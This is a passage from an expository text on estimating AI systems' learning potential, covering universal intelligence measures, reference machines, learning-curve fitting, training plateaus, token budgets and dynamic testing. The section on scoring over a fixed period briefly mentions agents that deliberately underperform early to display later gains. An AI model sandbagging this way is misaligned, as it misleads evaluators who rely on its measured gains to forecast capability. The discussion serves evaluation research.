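Suppose the shortest description of environment 1 takes 10 bits and those of environments 2 and 3 take 13 bits each. Environment 1 then has 2³ = 8 times the weight of each of the others. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With these weights, A is ahead by 52 to 47, so a difference of three bits is enough to reverse the ranking that equal weights gave.

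Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will usually say that 10 comes next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers followed by 58. Agents that expect simple patterns do better on average when simple environments have more weight. Narrow specialists also score poorly on the measure. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would do very well in the chess environment, but that is only one environment, and it is fairly complex and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter argue that a simple program that records which actions led to rewards would have a higher total score than Deep Blue.

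#### Objections to favouring simplicity

Occam's razor is a rule for choosing answers, but the environments in this measure are more like exam questions, and Hibbard says that harder questions should arguably count for more. No scheme can keep increasing the weight with difficulty indefinitely, because infinitely many weights with a finite total must eventually approach zero. But a scheme could do so up to some limit, and in Hibbard's own finite version the more complex environments may have more weight than the simple ones.

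According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the others. Although the cut-off depends on the programming language, Hibbard makes the general point that a finite number of environments always determines all but a tiny part of the score. A system that excelled only in the remaining environments could have great potential for difficult work but still get a low score.

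#### Why nobody can compute the complexity

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose a 9,000-bit program could. A programmer could then use it in a program of perhaps 10,000 bits that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity is above one million. The 10,000-bit program would produce a string whose shortest program is more than a million bits long, which is a contradiction.

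A tester can still find an upper limit on an environment's complexity by writing a program for it. The halting problem makes it difficult to show that no shorter program would work, since some of the shorter candidates may run for ever, so the weights remain provisional. If someone found a 10-bit program for environment 3, its weight would rise to match environment 1's. A's average would fall from 52 to 45 and B's would rise from 47 to 65. B would be ahead again, although the tester would have learned nothing new about either system.

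### How the reference machine affects the weights

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter's measure needs a *reference machine*, a universal machine that runs the programs whose lengths are measured. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) explain that on a machine resembling the programming language Lisp, environments that are easy to describe with lists would have short programs and large weights. On one resembling Prolog, a language for logical rules, environments with a logical structure would get more weight.

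Suppose that on a second reference machine, environment 3 takes 10 bits and the other two take 13. The weights become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A's average is then 38 and B's is 82, compared with 52 and 47 on the first machine.

Switching from one universal machine to another adds at most the length of a translation program to an environment's complexity, because any universal machine can imitate any other using such a program. Legg and Hutter expect the translator to be short for reasonable machines, but even a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2²⁰, or about a million. They acknowledge in *Universal Intelligence* that changing the machine can change how agents compare, though they expect the effect to be minor when the agents are highly intelligent and both machines are simple.

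Hibbard shows how bad an unsuitable machine can be. For any chosen environment, there is a reference machine on which that environment accounts for almost the whole score. The machine works as follows:

- If the program is the single bit 1, it runs the chosen environment, which therefore has a weight of 1/2.
- If the program begins with between 1 and n zeros followed by a 1, it produces nothing.
- If the program begins with n + 1 zeros, it removes them and runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would.

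With n = 20, the other environments have a total weight of less than one in a million. Someone could make A win by putting environment 1 first, or make B win by putting environment 3 first.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined before the measure existed. AIXI gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. In one possible environment, however, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If the measure uses a machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while agents that start differently score at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that any behaviour a program can carry out, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

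Leike and Hutter call these extreme machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator to and from some ordinary machine would exclude the worst cases, though somebody would still have to choose the ordinary machine. A tester who uses this measure has to defend that choice, much as a tester who sets the probabilities directly has to defend them.

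### Environments that contain other agents

People develop their abilities among other people, but a test environment generated by a short random program is very unlikely to contain another agent. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, compare testing intelligence in such environments to testing agents for Mars. They cite a study in which young children and chimpanzees had similar skills with space, quantities and causes, but the children did better on social tasks, a difference that a test without other agents could miss.

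They propose the *Darwin-Wallace distribution*, named after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, which gives more weight to environments containing agents that have survived a kind of natural selection. Its construction has five steps:

1. Draw a basic environment and m agents at random, with simpler ones more likely. All the agents can take the same actions and receive the same kinds of observation, so none has a better body than another.
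2. Let the agents act, and record each one's average reward R, which lies between −1 and 1.
3. At every step, remove each agent with probability δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where δ and ε are small numbers, and replace it with a new one.
4. At every step, replace the environment with probability c but keep the agents, so that those which adapt do better than those which specialise.
5. After i steps, work out how likely each kind of agent is to be present.

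The weight of an environment μ with agents π₁ to πₘ is then

2^(−K(μ)) × q(π₁) × q(π₂) × … × q(πₘ)

where q is the probability from the last step. Suppose δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01. An agent with the lowest possible average reward has an 11% chance of removal at each step, and an agent with the highest has a 1% chance. After 50 steps, the first has a 0.3% chance of having survived and the second has a 61% chance, if their averages stay the same. Successful agents therefore become more common, although they do not reproduce, mutate or inherit anything.

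The choice of environments could matter a good deal for an ability such as negotiation. A model that practises against beginners for a year may end up with different skills from one that practises against experts, even if the rules are the same.

The main drawback is that nobody can calculate the distribution, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity for both the environments and the agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that versions with a computable substitute would be intractable. A tester also has to choose m, i, c, the formula for removing agents and two reference machines, and each combination gives a different distribution. In theory, a single reference machine could produce approximately the same weights without simulated selection, so the proposal can be seen as an argument for a particular kind of reference machine. The proposal also treats the agents as independent of their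 environment, which its inventors admit is untrue of real evolution.

They suggest a more practical method, in which testers put agents together, keep those that score well, and test the next round of agents among them. But an agent that would do well among sophisticated rivals might do badly among simple ones and drop out early. The results also depend on whether agents compete for a limited supply of rewards or can share them. A year later, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo described many issues with implementing the proposal, and began with experiments on a few simple agents in competitive and cooperative settings.

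### Estimating from a sample of environments

After choosing a distribution, testers usually estimate an agent's average reward by drawing environments from it at random. Legg and Veness used this method to turn the universal measure into a working test. They generated random programs in BF, a language with only eight symbols, ran agents in the resulting environments, and averaged the rewards. They did not need to calculate the complexity of any environment, because shorter programs come up more often when each symbol is random.

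Some of the programs would never have finished, so Legg and Veness discarded any that needed more than 1,000 steps of computation to respond to an agent's action. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit. The limit made the test possible but also changed the distribution of environments, because it excluded those that need more computation, even if an agent might have learned a lot in them.

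To compare two agents, they used the same sample of environments for both, so that neither would get an easier set by chance. This makes the comparison more precise when the agents tend to do well in the same environments, as two versions of one program usually do. It would make the comparison of A and B less precise, because A does best where B does worst. With equal weights, the variance of the estimated difference would be 68% higher than with separate samples of the same size.

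#### When no environment in the sample produces the ability

Suppose a tester draws 60 environments independently, trains a copy of the system in each for the same period, and finds that none of the copies acquires the ability. Let p be the probability that training in a randomly drawn environment produces it. The chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.0487

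If the ability appeared in 5% of cases or more, 60 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the ability appears in fewer than 5% of cases. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 failures without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 2,995.

The draws have to be independent. If the 60 environments are 6 environments with ten almost identical versions of each, the tester learns little more than they would from 6 draws, and the upper limit is about 39%.

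The limit also does not apply to an environment that a skilled teacher designs. Suppose environments 2 and 3 had a combined probability of only 1%. A tester who drew 60 environments would miss both of them 55% of the time, and might conclude that B was unlikely to reach a score of 60. That would be true in a randomly chosen environment, but a teacher who knew about environment 3 could choose it and get B to 90. A teacher's choices also differ from random draws because a teacher can watch a system fail, change the lessons and try again.

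The limit also does not carry over to another distribution unless the tester knows how different the two are. If no environment is more than twice as likely in the new distribution as in the old one, the upper limit at most doubles, to 9.7%. If some environments are 21 times as likely, the calculation allows any frequency up to 100%. Customers might use only an environment that could not have appeared in the original sample, such as one built from a company's private records.

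### Changing the surroundings without training the model

A model's surroundings can change its results even when it learns nothing. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to write software around another, usually weaker, model to help it answer questions. This software, called a *harness*, could rewrite the questions, sort them by type, solve some of them with ordinary code, or check the form of the answers. The questions came from four benchmarks of *theory of mind*, which is reasoning about what others believe and want. For example, the model might have to predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away.

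The model that wrote the harness could test it on 195 sample questions. Qian and colleagues then tested the finished harness on 3,900 questions. In 57 of the 72 runs, the model using the harness was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Its accuracy improved in every one of these runs, rising on average from 0.488 without a harness to 0.763 with one. The best model-written harness raised its accuracy to 0.912, below the 0.939 it achieved with a harness designed by people.

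The other 15 runs used Google's Gemini-3.5-flash, which gained least. Its accuracy started at 0.761, and five builders raised it by an average of 0.110, compared with 0.262 for GPT-5.4-mini with the same builders. Among the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, Gemini-3.5-flash got worse in 9 and GPT-5.4-mini in none. The least helpful builder, Grok-0.1, added 0.075 to GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy and 0.019 to Gemini-3.5-flash's. A builder did not have to be stronger than the model it helped, since GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.193 from harnesses it wrote for itself.

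Qian and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to how much room each had to improve, which had a correlation of 0.75 with the gains. Their explanation is plausible, but some of the correlation comes from the arithmetic. A lower starting score increases both the room to improve and the gain, so errors in measuring the starting score would make them correlate even if the harness had no effect.

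The gains come from elicitation rather than learning, because the models' parameters did not change. Without the harness, GPT-5.4-mini would go back to 0.488.

Some of the correct answers did not involve the model. In the runs with a record of how the software reached its answers, accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the share of questions that code and fixed rules answered without the model. In one run, the code and rules answered nearly every question and scored 0.879. A tester who credited that score to GPT-5.4-mini would be measuring the code that Anthropic's Opus-4.7 had written.

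One could treat the model and its harness as a single system that improved as the builder revised the code. That is reasonable if a company plans to sell the two together, but the system's potential then depends on the builder's skill as well as on the model. To estimate what the model itself can learn, a tester has to keep the environment the same before and after training. If GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.80 with a new harness after a month of training, the tester would need to run the untrained version with the new harness to find out how much the training had added.

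## Comparing equal periods and extending learning curves

If a model gained 12 points in a month of training while its environment stayed the same, a tester might expect it to gain about 12 more in the next month. The tester can use the gain that this system or a similar one made over one period as evidence of the gain over a future period of equal length. The data are easy to get, because any training run with a few saved checkpoints supplies them, but the inference assumes that the two periods are comparable and that the system will keep learning in the same way.

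The invented systems A and B show how badly the simplest version can fail. Averaged over the three environments, each gains 10 points in its first 10 units of training, which leaves A ahead by 40 to 30. Over the next 90 units, A gains 5 points and B gains 33.3, which puts B ahead by 63.3 to 45. This reversal can't be predicted from the average gains over the first period. Adding another 10 points for every 10 units would also give A a final score of 130, which is above the maximum of 100.

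### What counts as an equal period

Whether two periods are equal depends on the unit. Suppose systems C and D are learning to write programs and, for the moment, improve in proportion to the number of examples they see.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per 1,000 examples | 20 points | 8 points |
| Examples per hour | 500 | 2,500 |
| Gain per hour | 10 points | 20 points |
| Compute per example | 1 unit | 4 units |
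| Gain per 1,000 units of compute | 20 points | 2 points |

D learns twice as fast as C in clock time, but C learns two and a half times as fast per example and ten times as fast per unit of compute. C is the better choice if only 1,000 worked examples of the task exist, while D is better for a developer with a deadline and plenty of examples and money. In reinforcement learning, the natural unit may be the interaction, especially when each attempt involves a robot or a laboratory experiment. Clock time is the least stable of these units, because doubling the number of processors can often cut the time for the same training by about half.

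Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, notes that machine learning researchers use "learning curve" for three different relationships. The horizontal axis may show the number of distinct examples, the number of updates the training program has made on a fixed set of examples, or the resources used for training. Reading 10,000 legal cases once and reading 1,000 cases ten times can take the same number of updates, but the second approach gives the model 9,000 fewer cases to learn from. A claim that learning is slowing down is therefore unclear unless it specifies what is on the axis. Novikov also requires that the conditions and the goal stay the same throughout. If the tasks get easier halfway through, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the learner.

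The stage of development matters too. Suppose a close relative of a model rose from 20 to 40 in its first month of training and from 40 to 55 in its second, while the model went from 20 to 40 in a week. A tester who matches the two by time will use the rest of the relative's first month to predict the model's next three weeks. A tester who matches them by score will use the relative's second month and expect a gain of 15 points, perhaps within a week, since the model has been learning about four times as fast. Matching by score seems more sensible to me only if the model started quickly because it learns faster in general, and it may have started quickly because a few early lessons were easy.

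### Fitting a learning curve

With several measurements, a tester can fit a curve and extend it. A common choice is

error = c + a × n^(−b)

Here n is the amount of training in some stated unit, and c is the limit that the error approaches as training continues. When n is 1, the error exceeds c by a, and b determines how quickly this excess shrinks. Each doubling of n multiplies the excess by 2^(−b), so periods on this kind of curve are comparable when each one doubles n. Going from 100 to 200 units removes the same proportion of the excess as going from 1 to 2.

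Suppose a model's error is 50% at n = 1, 40% at n = 2 and 34% at n = 4. The first doubling removed 10 points and the second removed 6, which is 0.6 times as much. If the pattern continues, later doublings will remove 3.6, 2.16 and so on, for a total of 6 × 0.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 9 points. The limit is therefore 34 − 9 = 25%. The curve has a = 25 and b = 0.74.

If the last error is 32% instead, the second doubling removed 8 points, or 0.8 times as much as the first. The later gains then add up to 8 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 32 points, and the limit is 0. A difference of two points in one measurement therefore changes the predicted limit from a quarter of the questions wrong to none.

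| Error at n = 4 | Implied limit | Forecast at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 30% | 30.3% |
| 34% | 25% | 26.2% |
| 33% | 16.7% | 20.6% |
| 32% | 0% | 13.1% |

An error of 31% would imply a limit of −50%, which is impossible, so the formula would not fit. On a test of 1,000 questions, an observed error of 34% has a margin of about 3 points either way from the choice of questions alone. Three measurements this imprecise give almost no information about the limit. Doubling n once more, to 8, would help, because the curves with limits of 25% and 0% predict errors of 30.4% and 25.6% at that point.

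The choice of formula matters as well. In an exponential curve, the excess shrinks by the same proportion with each equal *amount* of training rather than with each doubling:

error = c + a × e^(−gn)

This curve can also pass exactly through 50, 40 and 34, but its limit is 32.7%. The same three observations are therefore compatible with a model that will improve by another 9 points and with one that will improve by another 1.3 points.

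### Where the shape and the limit come from

We can sometimes work out from theory which learning curve to expect. In *Four Types of Learning Curves*, Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992) analysed machines that learn to make decisions from t examples. Using an approximation, they found four types of curve for how the chance of a wrong decision on a new example eventually falls as t increases.

| Learning situation | Error after t examples | Extra examples needed to cut the error to a tenth |
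|---|---|---|
| Deterministic machine, noiseless teacher, one correct setting of the parameters | a/t | 10 times as many |
| The same, with a whole region of correct settings | a/t² | About 3 times as many |
| Deterministic machine, noisy teacher | a/√t | 100 times as many |
| Machine that answers partly by chance, noisy teacher | c + a/t | 10 times as many, for the excess above c |

Only the last type has a limit above zero. A tester who knew which row applied could fix b in advance and would have one fewer number to estimate. In practice, nobody knows this for a large language model. The types also describe learning after many examples, and the early part of the curve may look quite different. Viering and Loog (2021) review later work in *The Shape of Learning Curves*. They report that many curves resemble a power law or an exponential, but conclude that no universal model exists. Some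 learners get worse with more data, which the formula cannot represent because its error never rises.

Novikov argues that the shape depends mainly on the environment. In the simplest version of the model behind this argument, a learner masters a situation the first time it occurs and never forgets it. The error is then the chance that the next situation is new:

error after D examples = Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)^D

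where pₖ is the probability of situation k. If there are 100 equally likely situations, the error is 37% after 100 examples, 13% after 200 and 2% after 400, which is an exponential curve. If a few situations are common and very many are rare, the learner masters the common ones quickly and then spends a long time waiting for the rest. When the kth most common situation has a probability proportional to 1/k², the error follows a power law with b = 1/2, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

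The same learner thus has two quite different curves, and a curve fitted in one environment is poor evidence about another. Novikov acknowledges that the model is very simple. It leaves out generalisation, in which mastering one situation helps with others, and which is most of what makes a trained network useful. Novikov also derives the same power law from two other causes, a mixture of fast and slow learners and a mixture of fast and slow components within one learner, so a tester can't infer from the curve how the system learns.

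The limit c can come from the training, so it isn't necessarily a limit of the system itself. If the learner in this model masters an unfamiliar situation with probability w when it occurs, and forgets a familiar one with probability u, its success rate approaches w/(w + u). With w = 0.3 and u = 0.1, it levels off at 75%, and halving u would raise the limit to 86%.

Something similar happens when networks are trained. A training program adjusts the parameters in steps, and each step contains some random error because the program estimates the best direction from a small batch of examples. For a simple class of problems, if the step size η stays constant, the excess loss settles at about ησ²/(2μ), where σ² measures the randomness and μ the curvature of the problem. Halving the step size halves this remaining loss, and shrinking the steps gradually on a suitable schedule removes it. Real networks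 are more complicated, but developers usually shrink the steps towards the end of a run. A checkpoint from the middle of the run may therefore seem to have stopped improving even though smaller steps would soon lower its error.

### Smooth averages and sudden learning

Psychologists drew smooth learning curves for most of the twentieth century, usually by averaging many animals or people. In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam looked at individual animals in several standard experiments and found that most of the smoothness came from the averaging. A typical animal showed little sign of learning for a while, then improved quite abruptly to nearly the level of a well-trained one.

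Suppose four rats each score 20 until they grasp a task and 80 from then on, and one rat grasps it in each of sessions 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their average scores in the five sessions are 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. The average rises steadily, although no rat ever scores between 20 and 80. The same problem arises when people, monkeys or pigeons learn to sort objects by a rule. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* explains that the average at any moment probably mixes learners who have found the rule with learners who have not.

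Individual animals do not always learn in a jump, however. Harris fitted curves to the responses of individual rats and found that responding often began late but then rose fairly gradually. A smooth exponential curve with a threshold fitted each rat as well as the more flexible curve that Gallistel and colleagues had suggested. On this account, the rat learns from the first trial but does not respond until it has learned enough to pass the threshold. An observer who sees no response during the early trials could conclude that the rat is not learning.

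A benchmark score is also an average, over questions instead of rats. A model's score on 1,000 questions can climb smoothly even if the model goes from failure to success on each question suddenly. The fitted curve may then forecast the score well but be useless for predicting when the model will answer a particular question correctly. For the same reason, it may not predict when a model will acquire one dangerous ability.

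### Plateaus in neural networks

Small networks can also improve suddenly after a long wait. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer Transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16. The first output copies the first number, and each later output is the sum of two neighbours, minus 17 if the sum is 17 or more. For a list that begins 3, 5, 16, the correct output begins 3, 8, 4. The model soon learned to copy the first number, made almost no visible progress for a long time, and then learned the rest very quickly.

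During the plateau, the model tended to repeat the same output. After about 50 training steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were identical to the next one. Its internal states for different positions in the list had also become nearly the same.

But the transformer's *attention*, which determines how much each position draws on the positions before it, was improving. In this task, only one or two earlier positions are relevant to each output. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of attention on those positions rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole of training. It was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the error had barely changed.

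To check that attention was the bottleneck, the researchers changed it directly. The model learned sooner when they multiplied the attention on the relevant positions by 10 from the start, and the plateau lasted much longer when they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2. A model that started with the attention from a finished training run learned the rest with no real plateau, while one that started with other parts from a finished run plateaued as usual.

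A flat stretch in a learning curve can therefore mean that a model has reached its limit or that it is about to improve a great deal, and a tester can't tell which from the error alone. Gopalani and Hu could tell by taking a measurement inside the network, but only because they knew the solution and so knew which positions were relevant. Nobody has a comparable solution for negotiation or for finding flaws in software. Gopalani and Hu also found the repetition and the near-identical internal states early in the pretraining of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. A tester can look for those signs without knowing the solution, but can't use them to work out when a particular ability will appear.

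Networks can also lose the ability to learn, so a forecast based on early gains can overestimate later ones. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a much simpler linear model achieves. This decline affected new tasks, unlike catastrophic forgetting, which affects old ones. They largely prevented it by continually resetting a small share of the network's least-used units. So, as with the step size, developers can change how much a system can still learn by changing the training method.

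### Scoring a system over a fixed period

Even with an agreed period, a tester must decide how to score what happens during it. Hernández-Orallo (2009), in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, imagines students who spend half an hour on exercises about an unfamiliar subject and get a mark after each one.

| Student | Exercises tried | Right | Share right | Right per hour |
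|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 20 |
| 2 | 42 | 18 | 43% | 36 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 8 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 100 |

The last two columns rank the students in exactly opposite orders. Student 4, who guesses very quickly, ranks last per exercise but first per hour.

One compromise is to multiply the share of correct answers by the square root of the number of exercises per hour. Student 2 then wins with 3.9, followed by student 1 with 3.7, student 3 with 2.5 and student 4 with 1. But a machine that guessed at 16 million exercises and got one in a thousand right would score 5.7 and beat them all. Hernández-Orallo points out that a fast enough guesser will come first under any score that keeps rising with speed. Giving everyone the same number of exercises avoids this problem, but then a test might last milliseconds or years if the system's speed is unknown.

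The solution starts with marks that run from −1 to 1 and exercises on which random guessing earns 0 on average, so a guesser's expected total is 0 at any speed. Hernández-Orallo calls such environments *balanced*. Averaging the marks over the exercises, instead of adding them up, then prevents a fast but mediocre system from getting a high score just by completing more exercises.

This leaves systems that choose when to stop. Someone who tosses a fair coin and can stop at any time can expect to finish with about 79% heads, by stopping after a lucky start. With marks of 1 for heads and −1 for tails, that is an average of 0.58 for pure chance. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo counts only the first n* of a system's n marks:

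n* = n × (time of the last action / total time), rounded down

Suppose a system earns ten marks in the first three minutes and then stops. After 15 minutes only the first two marks count, and after 30 minutes only the first one does. Soon after that, none count and the score is 0. Under this rule a system can't gain by stopping permanently, but it can still gain something by slowing down after a good run. Hernández-Orallo accepts that no measure removes this advantage entirely, and treats good timing as part of what the test measures.

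*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) builds the idea into a test for systems of any speed. The tester can stop the test at any time and get an approximate score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The difficulty adapts to the system, so a slow or weak one does not spend the whole period failing.

Another drawback of using the average over a period to estimate potential is that it includes the mistakes a system makes while learning. Student 3 gets everything right from early on, so the 80% average understates what that student can do by the end of the half-hour. Measuring the gain instead can reward the agents Hernández-Orallo warns of, which perform badly at first in order to show an impressive improvement later. A tester who uses a system's past gain to predict its future gain needs to be confident that the system did not deliberately underperform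 at the start.

### Weighting time and environments together

Legg and Hutter's universal measure adds up an agent's rewards over time and across environments, with a set of weights for each. Hibbard objects to how the two sets combine. The usual weights for time shrink with every step, so early rewards count most, and the weights for environments shrink as complexity increases. But an agent needs longer to learn a complex environment, and by the time it has learned one, its rewards there have lost most of their weight.

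Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and one environment has a complexity of 5 bits and another has 15 bits. A lucky reward on the first step in the simpler environment has a weight of 0.1 × 2⁻⁵. If an agent takes 50 steps to learn the more complex one and then acts perfectly forever, all its later rewards together have a weight of 0.9⁵⁰ × 2⁻¹⁵. The lucky reward counts about 20,000 times as much. As complexity increases without limit, the credit that even the best possible agent gets for what it learns approaches zero.

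Hibbard suggests giving each environment its own weights for time, so that agents have longer in the harder ones. Hibbard also gives an argument for the original arrangement, which is that learning quickly is part of intelligence, and weights that favour early rewards favour quick learners. If a test gave every agent as long as it needed to learn, a system that needs a week could score the same as one that needs a century.

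Hibbard's later *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* reports the two quantities separately. An agent plays a guessing game against simple machines, and each machine's role is to produce a sequence of zeros and ones that the agent can't predict. The agent passes against a machine if, after some point, it predicts every symbol correctly. Its result is a pair (m, t), where m is the largest size for which it passes against every machine up to that size, and t is the number of steps within which it learns to predict each of them.

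An agent with a result of (12, 1,000,000) reaches a higher level than one with (11, 500), but someone with time for only 1,000 steps would do better with the second. A single weighted total would hide that trade-off. The pair corresponds quite closely to the two parts of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's "quick and likely", with the level of difficulty in place of the likelihood. The measure's weaknesses are that the game tests only prediction and that one machine the agent cannot predict is enough to keep m low.

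### How long a system may work on a task

A similar problem arises in tests of present ability, where the tester must decide how long a system may work on each task. For a language model, the usual measure of this is the number of tokens it reads and writes, including its reasoning. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than usual. They tested three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and the software replaced old parts of a long session with summaries so that the models could keep working.

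| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
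| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A longer budget helps on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. On HealthBench, more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference.

These curves have plateaus too. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as nearly flat if, at the end of the range, the score was rising by less than one point for each tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models in a separate set of cybersecurity exercises with a budget of 50 million. On a long simulated attack with a budget of 100 million, the oldest and the newest of five models had levelled off, probably because the oldest had run out of steps it could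 manage and the newest had already completed most of the steps.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off at smaller budgets than the newer ones, which generally kept improving. A comparison at a small fixed budget can therefore understate how much better the newer models are.

Equal token budgets can produce different results depending on how models use them. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt succeeded 42% of the time, while at least one of ten attempts with a tenth of the tokens each succeeded 61% of the time. On FrontierMath the difference was only 3 percentage points, and some of the newest models did better with the single long attempt.

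McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound because they used simple, general methods and did not tailor the software to each benchmark. A team that did so might well get higher scores. But the bound applies only under their rules, some of which are generous. In half of the main runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. In the other half it received none, but a run still counted as a success if any submitted answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. A programmer whose tests catch every mistake can expect something like the first figure. Someone who cannot check the answer may get less than the second, since scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks.

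These gains come from elicitation, but they still affect estimates of learning, because every point on a learning curve comes from a test with some token budget. Suppose two checkpoints, a month of training apart, both score 20 with 50,000 tokens per task, but score 25 and 45 with 5 million. A tester using the smaller budget would see a plateau and might stop the training, even though tests with the larger budget show a 20-point gain over that month.

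## Training a system briefly to see how it learns

A learning curve shows how a system responded to the training it happened to receive. A tester can also choose a lesson, give it to the system and measure what changes. Psychologists have done this with children for decades and call it *dynamic testing*.

### Testing, teaching and testing again

The idea goes back to Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who died in 1934. In his best-known example, two children working alone can each solve problems typical of eight-year-olds, so an ordinary test would give them the same score. With hints and demonstrations, one can solve problems up to the level of twelve-year-olds, and the other only up to the level of nine-year-olds. Vygotsky called the gap between what a child can do alone and with help the *zone of proximal development*. The classic source in English is his essay on learning and development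 in school-age children, retranslated by Stanley Mitchell (Vygotsky, 2017).

In most modern dynamic tests, the tester either tests, teaches and tests again, or responds to each wrong answer with a more explicit hint and counts how many hints the child needs. *Dynamic assessment as a predictor of reading development* (Dixon, Oxley and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dutch test in which children played a computer game that taught them to match speech sounds with Hebrew letters. They then had three minutes to read as many common Dutch words as they could, written in those letters. The script was unfamiliar to all of them, so how much they had already read at home mattered less. A test like this also works at the start of school, when most children score close to zero on an ordinary reading test.

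Dynamic tests seem to predict later achievement about as well as ordinary tests do, and using both is better than using one. Caffrey and colleagues, cited by Dixon and colleagues, reviewed 24 studies and found that the two kinds of score correlated about equally with later achievement, but that the dynamic scores still added some information. In Dixon and colleagues' own review of 18 studies of reading, dynamic tests of decoding and of awareness of speech sounds explained an extra 1% to 21% of the variation in how much children's word-reading accuracy grew. The median study had only 120 children.

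Even the top of that range is a modest improvement. If ordinary tests explain 40% of the variation, a dynamic test that explains another 5% reduces the typical prediction error by only 4%, and one that explains another 21% reduces it by 19%. In *Does Dynamic Assessment Offer an Alternative Approach*, a review of tests for reading disorder, the advantage of dynamic tests appeared to shrink as children got older and ordinary tests became more informative. The lesson in a dynamic test should also resemble the ability being predicted. *Dynamic Assessment of Reading Difficulties* describes a study by Hamers and colleagues in which reading results correlated more strongly with a learning test about reading than with a general learning test or an IQ test.

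Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment*, raise a more basic problem with the example of a pupil called Olivia. Olivia has low scores at school, but a dynamic test indicates a lot of untapped potential. If nothing about Olivia's schooling changes, that potential will probably never show, and the prediction will look wrong. How well a dynamic test predicts therefore depends on the education that follows it. (Elliott and colleagues distinguish dynamic testing, which aims at better measurement, from dynamic assessment, which aims at better teaching. They are disappointed with the results of the second.)

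Gains are also harder to measure than scores, because a gain contains the errors of two tests. If both tests have the same spread and the same reliability R, and their scores correlate at r, then

reliability of the gain = (R − r) / (1 − r)

If two good tests each have a reliability of 0.9 and the correlation between them is 0.8, the gain from one to the other has a reliability of only 0.5, so half of the variance in measured gains is error.

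### Giving copies of a model the same lesson

A training trial is the machine version of a dynamic test. A tester copies a checkpoint, tests the copy, trains it on a fixed set of examples for a fixed number of steps, tests it again in the same way and then discards it. Repeating the trial with fresh copies reduces the error in the estimate of how much the score improves.

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Second Run*, used training trials to judge whether pre-training was still improving a language model. Their model, 801-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters and learned from 11.8 trillion tokens over three months, in a run too expensive to repeat. At intervals during the run, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 6.33 billion tokens of examples, about 0.05% of the amount used in pre-training. Mathematics, science and programming each made up just under a third of the examples, and the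 rest taught the model to follow instructions.

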